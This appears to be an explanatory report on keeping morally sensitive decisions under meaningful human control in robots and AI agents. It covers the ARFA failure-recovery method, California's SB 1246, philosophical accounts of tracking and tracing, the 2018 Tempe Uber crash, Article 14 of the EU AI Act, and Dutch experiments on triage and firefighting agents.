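When several people can help, the system also has to choose between them. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, developed a method called ARFA for a robot that can ask either a remote operator or someone in the same room. It estimates each person's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness, and compares these with what the failure requires. It then calculates a score for each person:

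*score = k × [u(1 + t)/(1 + u) − w]*,

where *k* is how well the person's abilities match the failure, *u* is its urgency, *t* is higher for people who have resolved failures quickly, and *w* is the person's share of all the time spent on repairs so far. The person with the higher score gets the request, and the software updates its estimates after seeing how they did.

Suppose a failure has an urgency of 1. The local operator is a perfect match (*k* = 1) and fast (*t* = 0.7), but has done 70% of the work, so their score is 1 × (0.85 − 0.7) = 0.15. The remote operator is a slightly worse match (*k* = 0.8) and slower (*t* = 0.4), but has done only 30% of the work, so their score is 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.32. The robot therefore asks the remote operator, sparing the busier local one.

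Genua and colleagues tested the method with 20 people in pairs. A robot collected medicines from shelves while both participants solved Sudoku puzzles, one at a remote screen and the other in the room wearing an augmented-reality headset. The researchers staged five kinds of failure, such as a failed grasp or an object too large for the gripper. After practising, each pair took turns handling failures for 20 minutes so that the software could learn their abilities. They then worked with both ARFA and random assignment, in random order.

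| Measure | Random | ARFA |
|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved within the time limit | 69% | 85% |
| Total time spent on failures | 313 s | 258 s |
| Time to finish the whole task | 633 s | 572 s |
| Difference in repair time between the two people | 132 s | 34 s |
| Sudokus solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

All the differences except the one for Sudoku were statistically significant. But random assignment is easy to beat because it often gives a remote person a task that someone in the room could do in seconds. A fairer test would compare ARFA with a simple rule, such as asking the local person only when the task is physical.

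The formula for *k* averages three abilities, so *k* can hide a complete lack of one, as the point totals in the ladder of trust can. Only the local operator can move an object that is too large for the robot. If the remote operator scores 0 for physical ability and 1 for the other two, *k* is about 0.67, and with the other numbers unchanged their score is 0.27. That is still higher than 0.15, so the robot would ask the remote operator, who cannot move the object.

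The study used one robot and did not test many simultaneous failures. Better assignment can help a team handle requests faster, but the queue will still grow if requests arrive faster than the team can handle them. ARFA also depends on advance information about what each type of failure requires, so it would have difficulty with an unfamiliar emergency.

### California's Senate Bill 1246

California's governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), companies with driverless cars have already had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds since July 2026, and to direct their fleets away from an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message. The text of the new law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246*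 (2026), adds these main duties:

- Companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions that their own planning identifies, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request.
- They must immediately send a local technician when a car is stuck, blocks traffic or creates a hazard, or when an emergency official asks for one. The technician must be able to move or tow the car.
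- If a fleet-wide failure may create a traffic hazard or hinder emergency crews, they must immediately tell local authorities where the affected cars are and what state they are in.
- They must report their response times to the state every quarter, and the state must publish summaries.

Cities and counties can sue for up to $5,000 for each violation of the rules on technicians and fleet-wide failures. They can also seek up to $10,000 for each commercial car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes begin when an official requests a technician, so this penalty would apply to a car that blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes only if an official had made the request in the first 10 minutes.

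An earlier version of the law required at least one remote worker for every three passenger cars. The final law has no fixed ratio, which is sensible in one respect, because a ratio that is wasteful on a normal day could still be too low in a power cut. But companies now decide how many simultaneous sessions to prepare for, and a company that plans only for independent failures could install too little capacity and not find out until the next emergency.

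The duty to respond immediately also has an exception for cars that lose their mobile connection because of a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control. The exception is reasonable because remote helpers cannot answer requests they never receive, but an earthquake could cause such a failure. The law still requires companies to send technicians to stuck cars, and leaves the state's motor vehicle department to set guidelines for how soon they should arrive.

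## How can morally sensitive decisions stay with people?

A remote helper who answers a robotaxi's request may have to decide without enough time or information to decide well, which is more serious when the decision is morally sensitive. Meaningful human control means that a system responds to human moral reasons and that people can trace its conduct to someone who understands it. The term comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many participants agreed that humans should stay in control of lethal force, but they had no detailed account of what this would require.

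Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that being involved isn't enough for meaningful control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on affects what the system does without really choosing anything. They therefore adapt a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

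Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts behind them, so it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. Its answers were good, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The warehouse robot would have a similar fault if it had learned to recognise people by their reflective jackets, because it would stop doing what the commander wanted once the missing worker took the jacket off.

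Tracing requires that at least one of the people who design or operate the system can understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for the system. Nobody meets this condition if, for example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

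A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack and it does what the commander intended, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is to blame.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties in *Meaningful human control* to make the conditions easier to build for. The team should define the situations in which using the system is morally acceptable and keep it within them. People and AI agents should have compatible pictures of the task and of each other. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Finally, the AI agents' actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who know they are responsible.

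### Does tracking show who is responsible?

Some researchers also use tracking to work out who is responsible for a system's behaviour. On this view, if a car fully responds to its driver's intentions, the driver is fully responsible for what the car does. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that tracking can't be used to determine responsibility in this way.

Veluwenkamp concludes that systems should track normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action, rather than whatever the people in charge happen to want. For example, a surgeon might want to finish an operation early to get to a dinner. This motivates the surgeon but doesn't justify rushing, so a surgical robot shouldn't respond to it.

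But normative reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. If a cut would injure the patient, the surgeon, the robot's designer and the hospital's director all have the same reason to avoid it. In classical utilitarianism, which requires everyone to produce as much happiness as possible, all moral reasons are shared in this way. When the robot avoids the cut, it responds to a reason that all three people share, so we can't tell from its response which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers to keep tracking as a requirement for how the system behaves, and to let tracing alone determine who is responsible.

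Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that people's roles give them reasons that others don't have. A supervisor, for example, has duties to particular students. An AI agent that tracks the reasons that come with someone's role does connect its conduct to that person. Baum and colleagues accept that their reply covers only cases where someone has such a role.

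It works best when that role is clear. In an operating theatre, though, the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the hospital all have duties to the same patient. To find out who was responsible for a particular cut, an investigator would have to ask who set up the robot and who understood what it might do, which are questions about tracing. Veluwenkamp's version therefore seems simpler for assigning responsibility. The dispute matters less to engineers, since both sides want the robot to respond to good reasons.

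### Four arrangements for a surgical robot

Van der Waa and colleagues describe four team design patterns for moral decisions. In one of their examples, a surgical robot encounters a complication, and treating it could leave the patient with a lower quality of life than they had agreed to accept.

Suppose the robot is removing a brain tumour, and the last part lies next to tissue the patient needs for speech. Before the operation, she said she would rather have a shorter life than lose her speech.

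| Arrangement | Who detects the issue | Who decides | What the handover needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon watches everything | Surgeon | Surgeon | A robot that can stop and resume at any time | The surgeon is overloaded or bored and misses the issue |
| The surgeon watches only for moral issues | Surgeon | Surgeon | A robot that can stop and explain what is at stake | The surgeon misses the issue, or the explanation is slanted |
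| The robot calls the surgeon | Robot | Surgeon, with the robot's help | A surgeon on standby and enough time for a full briefing | The robot misses the issue, or the briefing is slanted or too slow |
| The robot decides | Robot | Robot | No handover during surgery, but people must give it their values beforehand | The values are wrong, incomplete or out of date |

If the surgeon watches everything, they can stop the robot when it gets close to the speech tissue, so the robot needs no moral knowledge. The surgeon is responsible for the decisions they make and for those they miss, at least if they had a fair chance to notice them. But hours of routine cutting are hard to watch closely. Van der Waa and co-authors warn that the surgeon may become a scapegoat if a team applies this arrangement badly, for instance by asking one surgeon to watch several robots.

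A surgeon who watches only for moral issues no longer has to follow the technical work, so the robot has to supply the information the surgeon lacks. Suppose the surgeon stops the robot and is about to remove the rest of the tumour by hand. The robot repeats what the patient said and explains how each option would affect her speech, so the surgeon can decide with the patient's wishes in mind instead of acting on instinct. The robot needs enough moral knowledge to select the relevant facts.

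The agent's choice of what to report can also influence the decision. "She will probably keep her speech" and "she may never speak again" could both accurately describe the same risk. The arrangement may not save much attention either. Van der Waa and his co-authors admit that watching for moral issues might be as demanding as watching everything, and a surgeon probably couldn't spot the danger to the patient's speech without following where the robot was cutting.

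If the robot is responsible for calling the surgeon, the surgeon can do unrelated work until it does. When the robot detects the conflict, it stops and reports its progress, the patient's condition and why the next step is morally sensitive. The surgeon then takes over by remote control. The robot helps the surgeon decide, perhaps by ruling out options that conflict with the patient's wishes or by suggesting what surgeons did in similar cases.

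This saves the surgeon far more time, but the surgeon can't step in unless the robot calls. The surgeon also depends on the robot for almost everything except the final choice. If the robot wrongly rules out an option, it has already made part of the moral decision. A long briefing could also delay the decision until it no longer matters.

If the robot decides, people can influence the moral choice only through what they told it earlier. The hospital might ask the patient to choose between pairs of possible outcomes, build her answers into the robot's decision model and let the robot operate alone. An investigator could later trace the robot's choice to those answers. In 2020, van der Waa and his co-authors considered this arrangement impossible with existing technology.

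Better AI would remove only some of the obstacles. When the patient said she didn't want to lose her speech, she may have meant permanently, and might have accepted a few weeks of slurred speech. People's values also change, so someone has to judge when to ask again.

A hospital could combine these arrangements in one operation. The robot might stop a sudden bleed by itself but call the surgeon to decide about the tumour, because that decision can wait.

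### The robot has to know when to call

An agent that calls a person only for moral decisions must itself recognise which decisions are moral, and having the robot call the surgeon can't remove this difficulty. If the robot doesn't recognise that the next cut endangers the patient's speech, it makes the cut, and so in effect makes the moral decision without anyone having decided that her speech is worth risking.

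Such a miss may also be hard to find afterwards, because the robot would have recorded a routine cut. False alarms are easier to notice. Suppose the robots in a large hospital make 10,000 choices a month, of which 20 are morally sensitive. If their software detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will call a surgeon about 118 times a month, but only 18 of those calls will concern a moral issue. The surgeons may start to treat the calls as a nuisance. Setting the software to flag fewer choices would reduce the interruptions, but the robots would then make more than two morally sensitive decisions a month without anyone knowing.

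Designers could avoid some of this by using triggers that require no moral understanding. For instance, the robot might call a person before any cut within five millimetres of the speech tissue. This rule is easy to test, but distance is only a stand-in for what matters to the patient. A singer might care just as much about damage elsewhere that affected her control of pitch, and the rule wouldn't trigger a call.

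A moral issue may also appear only across many decisions. Baum and his co-authors imagine an AI agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full diary. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, because their requests tend to come at short notice. The research leader cares about supervising students and would object to this pattern, but an agent that checked each refusal separately would find no reason to refer any of them to her.

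They propose that she regularly inspect what the agent has done and revise its instructions. Surgeons could similarly review a random sample of operations in which the robot never called. This would help them estimate how many moral issues it misses, though the review would come too late to help the patients in the sample.

### Settling the moral part in advance

If nobody can be reached during an operation, people can still make some of the moral decisions beforehand. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a pattern in which people settle the morally sensitive part of a task before the operation and the machine does the rest during it. For example, a commander forbids a surveillance drone to fly low over civilians, and the drone then follows that rule without further human input.

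They give three reasons why armed forces want machines that can act without live human control. A building or an enemy may block the radio signal, an attack may come too fast for a person to respond, or there may be too many machines for the available operators. In such cases, a pattern that relies on calling someone would fail when the team needed it.

Deciding early gives people more time to think but less information about the situation. Van Diggelen and his co-authors therefore recommend making moral decisions in advance as far as possible while letting people adjust them at the last minute. In one of their patterns, people prepare the decision beforehand and keep control until the machine carries it out. A team using this pattern would need a rule for what happens if it loses contact with the machine before the final confirmation. Holding fire is a sensible default for an attack, but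 it could be fatal for a ship defending itself against a missile.

How much a person has decided depends on how much their instruction leaves open. Van Diggelen and his co-authors compare three systems. A guided torpedo carries out a decision somebody made at launch, a mine explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship, and an uncrewed vessel has orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat. There is no sharp boundary between these cases, but the vessel makes much more of the moral decision than the torpedo does.

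The warehouse commander faces the same choice when planning for the robot to lose contact and then find two people. The instruction "Lead out the nearer one first" leaves the robot little to interpret, but the person further away might be in much greater danger. "Lead out whoever is in greater danger" is a better principle, but it requires the robot to judge how badly each person is hurt and how fast the fire is spreading. The more precise instruction keeps more of the decision with the commander, but the vaguer one may produce a better rescue.

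Another option is to restrict where a machine may act alone. Goalkeeper, an anti-missile gun for ships, can fire by itself, but navies use that mode only against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. This works because the situation is simple enough for people to judge beforehand, unlike a street with civilians in it.

Researchers disagree about whether decisions made in advance give people enough control over weapons. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Peter Asaro and others insist that a human operator must initiate each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks commanders can keep control by following NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that humans can have control without acting just before an attack, but they doubt that current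 procedures are sufficient. A commander would have to judge, among other things, how the weapon will behave around civilians and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. If commanders can't do that, following the procedure won't meet the tracing condition.

Baum and his co-authors apply prior control to AI agents that carry out long series of actions. They propose a written "normative agenda" that states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand control back. In the tumour operation, the surgeon could authorise the robot to stop any bleed at once but require it to hand back control before it puts the patient's speech at risk. This would still depend on the robot recognising that risk.

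### Who gets the blame?

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the problem for machines that learn. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, the argument is that people can be blamed only for what they could predict and control, and machine learning can make prediction and control very difficult. Robert Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons, because the laws of war require someone to be justly responsible for the deaths these weapons cause.

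Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns of a different danger, that people will blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of Elish's argument by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system instead, because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame.

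A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of the argument. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

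The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Drivers in takeover experiments take, on average, more than twice that long to respond, so an alert at that point would have come too late. The main protection was the operator's attention, but she was looking down towards her phone, as Bus & Motorcoach News reported from the investigation.

Uber had made her attention more important. Streetsblog USA reported that the company had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which wasn't compatible with its software. Five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its Arizona test team had no formal safety plan.

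In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the collision. It also criticised Uber for poor safety practices and weak supervision of its operators. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

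A check from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about AI agents that write software, can help assess whether the operator was a moral crumple zone. People carry responsibility without control if they lack the authority to stop the action, access to the relevant information, the tools to change what happens, or time to intervene. The operator had the authority to stop the car, and she had a brake and steering wheel. She couldn't see that the software kept reclassifying Herzberg, but she could have seen the road. The NTSB concluded that if she had been watching, she would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

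She therefore wasn't blamed for a system she could not control. Elish's argument applies better to who was punished. Uber had given one person a monotonous job that people are known to do badly and had removed two of the backups, yet only that person faced criminal charges. The case would be a much clearer moral crumple zone if the car had demanded a takeover 1.2 seconds before the impact from a driver who was allowed to look away.

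Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that an apparent gap is either an accident for which nobody is to blame or a case where somebody is indirectly to blame, like a drunk driver who could no longer control the car but could have decided not to drink. On that reasoning, Uber's managers could share the blame for Herzberg's death because of decisions they made months before, even though none of them could have braked that night.

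They think the real problem is a "control gap", in which a machine has the power to cause harm but lacks the moral control that it ought to have or at least imitate. Such a gap creates an unacceptable risk even if no accident happens, so people have a duty to close it, for example through meaningful human control or safety engineering. This change of focus is helpful because a hospital can look for control gaps before it uses a robot. But it may not satisfy a victim's family who are told that a machine's fatal choice was nobody's fault.

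In such cases, Baum and his co-authors argue that someone who had the chance to take precautions before putting an agent to work should have to answer for what it does, even if they did nothing wrong. A hospital director could then owe the family an explanation without deserving blame. When an organisation finds that someone is responsible for something they can't control, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends the more practical step of moving the responsibility to whoever already has the controls. The alternative is to give the controls to the person responsible. In Tempe, Uber could have done some of both by restoring the second operator and making a named manager answerable for the decision to test with only one operator.

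### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of the conditions for human control. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, law enforcement and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people who do this must be able to:

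- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, two competent people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, which should make it harder to shift blame onto an unprepared employee.

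Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed Article 14, which was due to apply from August that year. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A surgical robot would normally fall under the later date.

Article 14 doesn't specify who should detect a moral issue or require that a person decide it. A hospital could probably comply with any of the arrangements in which a surgeon can understand and stop the robot. A robot that decides alone while nobody watches would be harder to justify, although Baum and his co-authors say that control through instructions given in advance is arguably compatible with the article.

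The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not cover other weapons, such as armed drones.

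## What have experiments on sharing moral decisions found?

A person with the authority to take back a moral decision from an AI agent might leave it unused because they are overworked, trust the agent or don't see that the decision is a moral one. Only a few studies have examined what people do when an agent shares such decisions with them. The four main studies come from overlapping groups at TNO, a Dutch research institute, and Delft University of Technology, so there has been little independent replication. Two simulate a hospital and two concern firefighting.

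### Triage with too few beds

For *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) asked seven health professionals to sort patients during a simulated pandemic. In each round, 16 patients needed a place in intensive care, on a ward or at home, and their health got worse while they waited. The professionals worked first alone, then with an agent that gave advice, then with one that divided the patients between itself and them, and finally with one that made every decision while they watched.

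The agent that divided the patients gave each one 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones or 1 for mild ones. Before the round, each professional answered questions about whether age, profession, gender and family situation should matter, and each answer could add or subtract a quarter of a point. A patient with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care. If two patients had the same score and only one bed was left, the agent passed both to the professional, who could also overrule the division at any time.

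The agent therefore treated a tie as the sign of a moral decision. If two patients were equally ill but one had children, and the professional had said that this should matter, their scores would differ by half a point. There would be no tie, so the agent could decide who got the last bed without asking anyone.

The professionals liked the speed of this arrangement and valued being able to overrule the agent, but most found it hard to keep an overview. They shared the beds with the agent, so each patient it sent to intensive care changed what they could do for their own patients. Several felt they had to follow all the patients, including the agent's. When people and an agent share a scarce resource, giving the agent half the decisions may reduce the attention people need by much less than half.

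Participants rarely read the agent's explanations during the task, although they called them useful afterwards. One said of the agent that decided everything, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Participants did not feel responsible for that agent's decisions, even though it was applying values they had given it. This is a problem for settling moral questions in advance, because people who feel no responsibility for a machine's choices have little motive to check them.

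The agent's advice carried its own risk, because many of the professionals changed their minds when it differed from their own view. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from the answers of ten people who were not experts.

The findings come from interviews with seven people who met the three agents in the same order, so they are better for revealing problems than for ranking the arrangements. The paper's ranking is also unclear, because it gives the number who preferred the advising agent as three in one place, five in another and all seven in a third.

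### A larger triage experiment

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, ran a similar task with 21 participants, none with a medical background. The experiment took place in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would soon have to ration care. Participants had three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients. Everyone first worked alone and then tried the three arrangements in random order. When dividing the patients, the agent now passed near-ties as well as ties to the participant, and warned the participant if a shortage of beds forced it to give a patient less care than it had intended.

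The researchers proposed three measures of meaningful human control: whether the participant felt in control, whether the team followed ethical guidelines, and whether it followed the participant's moral values.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Compliance with guidelines | Best when the participant and agent divided the patients, followed by advice. Participants alone and the agent alone did not differ significantly. |
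| Self-rated control | No significant difference |
| Contentment with the decisions | No significant difference |
| Moral burden | Lower when the agent decided everything than in any other condition |
| Personal moral values | No detectable link with the decisions in any condition |

The compliance result is the most encouraging evidence for dividing moral work, because the human and the agent together did better than either alone. Some of the gain over working alone may come from practice, because participants always worked alone first. But practice doesn't explain why dividing the patients did better than the other two arrangements with an agent.

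The measure of compliance is rough, however. One ambulance nurse with over 20 years of experience judged which choices would follow the guidelines for each patient, without considering how many beds were free. Sending a gravely ill patient to the ward could therefore count as a violation even when intensive care was full. Saving the last bed for a sicker patient who might arrive later could also count as a violation, and the researchers thought some participants did this. Overall, only 54% of decisions complied. Compliance also doesn't prove that a person is in control, because a well-programmed agent could follow the guidelines without human supervision.

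The measure of personal values failed. The researchers asked participants whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who got a bed, then checked whether their decisions matched their answers. The match was close to zero even when participants worked alone. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that abstract questions did not make people think deeply enough about their values. The scoring may also have hidden a real link between values and decisions. If a participant favoured married patients, sending a married patient home counted as a mismatch, even if the patient was only mildly ill and didn't need a bed.

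In the abstract, the researchers state that participants who received advice or divided the patients "were able to exercise more control". These participants complied better with the guidelines, but they did not feel significantly more in control. In the conclusion, the researchers also describe people as more likely to be discontented with the decisions of an agent that works alone, but this difference was not significant either. With 21 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in how people felt. But of the three proposed measures of control, only compliance distinguished between the arrangements.

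### Measuring whether a person is in control

In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Delft researchers Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) discussed with five experts how to test a robot that makes routine decisions itself and passes morally sensitive ones to a person. The experts, who came from engineering, law, human factors and computer science, responded to six deliberately provocative statements in an online meeting of about an hour and a half.

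One idea was to look at what the person does when the robot keeps a decision for itself. There are four possibilities.

| The decision the robot keeps | The person takes it back | The person leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Is morally sensitive | Hit | Miss |
| Is not morally sensitive | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of sensitive decisions that the person takes back. Suppose the warehouse robot wrongly keeps ten sensitive decisions, and the commander takes back seven of them along with 14 harmless ones. The hit rate is 70%, although only a third of the commander's interventions were necessary. Two of the experts thought that the hit rate matters for meaningful human control but unnecessary interventions do not. This is reasonable for a single decision, but unnecessary interventions take time. The triage professionals were already struggling to follow the agent's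 patients, and each unnecessary intervention would have left them less attention for later decisions.

The experts also thought researchers should find out why a person missed something. They all saw a miss caused by overload as a sign of a lack of control, because the job demanded more than the person could do. If the person lacked experience, training might help. One bad outcome is weak evidence in either case, since someone in full control can still make a mistake.

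To combine several kinds of evidence, the researchers adapted the cascade approach from research on automated cars. It scores a person separately on different aspects of control, and the lowest score becomes the final one. The version the researchers later used has five scores between 0 and 1, which cover how much control the person felt, how well they knew the situation, how well they understood the agent, whether they intervened correctly, and how far they accepted moral responsibility. The experts advised looking at all the scores, because the final one doesn't show which aspect needs work.

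### An agent that scores moral sensitivity

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) applied this method in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*. They had 72 participants work with an artificial agent to search for victims in a simulated burning office building. Each participant worked with two agents, one of which kept many more decisions for itself. Participants could always take a decision back or give one to the agent.

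Four kinds of decision came up: whether to keep searching or switch to fighting the fire, whether to extinguish a fire or evacuate victims first, whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in to rescue someone critically injured. For each kind, the agents used a formula to predict how morally sensitive the decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6. Firefighters in Rotterdam helped choose what the formulas should include, and 54 people then rated example situations. The formula for choosing between searching and fighting the fire is

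*M = 0.37 + V + 0.002R + L*.

*V* is 0 if there are no victims, 3.74 if their number is unknown, 4.63 if there is one and 4.65 if there are several. *R* is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. *L* is 0.39 if nobody has found the source of the fire and 0 otherwise.

The less autonomous agent passed decisions scoring above 3.5 to the participant, and the more autonomous agent passed those scoring above 5.0. With 100 minutes left, the agents would act as follows.

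| Situation | Calculation | Score | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known victim, unknown source | 0.37 + 4.63 + 0.20 + 0.39 | 5.59 | Person decides | Person decides |
| Unknown number of victims, known source | 0.37 + 3.74 + 0.20 + 0 | 4.31 | Person decides | Agent decides |

For this decision, the formula amounts to a simpler rule. If there is a known victim, the score is always above 5.0 while the building stands, so both agents pass the decision on. If there are no victims, both keep it. The agents differ only when the number of victims is unknown. A second victim adds only 0.02 to the score.

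To set the thresholds, the researchers had also asked the raters how comfortable they would be with an agent making each decision, on a scale from −3 to +3. A line fitted to the answers crossed from comfort to discomfort at a sensitivity of 4.2. They treated this as the appropriate threshold and chose one lower and one higher value, about equally far from it.

With the higher threshold, the agent makes some grave decisions alone. For rescuing a critically injured victim, the score is 6.47 − 0.05*R*, with deductions if the temperature is below the safety limit or the victim is close to the source of the fire. If neither deduction applies and 30 minutes remain (*R* = 30), the score is 4.97. The more autonomous agent would then decide by itself whether to send firefighters into dangerous heat.

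### What the participants did

The less autonomous agent gave participants 71% of the decisions, and the more autonomous agent gave them 19%. Participants agreed more with how the less autonomous agent divided the decisions, and they overrode it less often. They also had more moral trust in it, but did not trust its ability significantly more.

| Average score | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent | Significant difference? |
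|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust, 0 to 7 | 5.81 | 5.44 | Yes |
| Trust in ability, 0 to 7 | 5.92 | 5.65 | No |
| Meaningful human control | 51% | 47% | Yes |

The difference in control is small, and some of it comes from how control was scored. A participant who never intervened got full marks for intervening correctly with the less autonomous agent, but with the other agent they lost marks for every decision scored between 4.2 and 5.0 that they left alone. The most common reason for a low final score was a poor understanding of the agent, which the researchers tested partly with questions such as which victim it had found in a certain office. Someone could forget that and still judge well whether the agent should make the next decision.

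Only 53% of participants (38 people) noticed a difference between the two agents. Of these, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent and 11 preferred the more autonomous one. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement. The results for trust and agreement support this conclusion, but the 22 people who stated that preference were fewer than a third of all participants.

With the more autonomous agent, participants took back an average of only 27% of the decisions scored between 4.2 and 5.0. The researchers suggest that people struggled to act on their responsibility. Participants may also have been content to let the agent decide, since 4.2 was only an average of other people's comfort. In interviews, those who left decisions to the agent mostly said they did so because they trusted it. Either way, a designer who sets the threshold too high cannot count on people to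 correct it.

### Explaining the consequences

All participants saw the agent's predicted sensitivity score. One group received no further information, a second saw how much each feature of the situation had contributed to the score, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

Participants who saw the consequences overrode the agents more often than either of the other groups, and took back more decisions. This is evidence that the content of an explanation matters. Knowing that an unknown fire source added 0.39 to a score may help an engineer, but it doesn't remind people that a firefighter could die.

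The explanations had no significant effect on either kind of trust, on participants' stated agreement or on the overall control score. The researchers add in the abstract that explaining consequences had its effect "especially when moral sensitivity is higher". They base this on a graph of the more autonomous agent's decisions, in which the share that participants took back rose at moral sensitivity scores above 4.1. They report no statistical test of that pattern, and each point on the graph represents an average of about 25 decisions.

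The experiment also doesn't show that people made better decisions after taking them back. Most participants rescued every victim, and neither the explanations nor the choice of agent significantly affected how many they saved. The researchers wrote the consequences by hand before the study. In a real fire, an agent would have to predict them, and a wrong prediction could mislead the person relying on it.

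### Do people want to decide, and do they decide freely?

In other settings, some people choose to pass moral decisions to a machine. In an experiment described in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and another person. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, even though it took longer, and those who did gave away significantly less. Less generous people may have been more likely to involve the AI, so using it didn't necessarily make people less generous. But a team that lets people hand uncomfortable decisions to an AI should expect some to do it for the wrong reasons.

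Giving people the final decision doesn't guarantee that they will decide independently or feel fully responsible. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, participants worked without AI support, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their choices in morally difficult situations, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without AI support.

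An AI can also narrow the options before a person chooses. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an AI gave people overseeing a simulated drone one, two, four or six actions to choose from. Their judgements of who was responsible did not differ significantly between two, four and six options. They could reject every option, but did so in only 50 of 2,800 decisions. If the AI had left out the best action, people would rarely have caught the omission by rejecting the whole list.

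The firefighting researchers recruited from their university and personal contacts, and 68 of their 72 participants were under 35. Working face to face kept people engaged, but it is hard to know whether experienced fire commanders would have intervened more often, or whether anyone would behave the same way with real lives at stake. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied the delegation of moral decisions to AI with a much larger sample of 5,639 participants across two experiments.

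### When the agent misjudges the situation

None of the four Dutch studies deliberately made an agent misjudge how sensitive a decision was, although this is when human supervision matters most. The firefighting experiment came closest, because the more autonomous agent kept decisions that the average rater would rather have left to a person. But participants could see the sensitivity score, so a 4.8 on a decision the agent kept would serve as a warning. If the agent had overlooked a victim, it might have displayed 0.6, and the supervisor would have had to notice the mistake without that warning.

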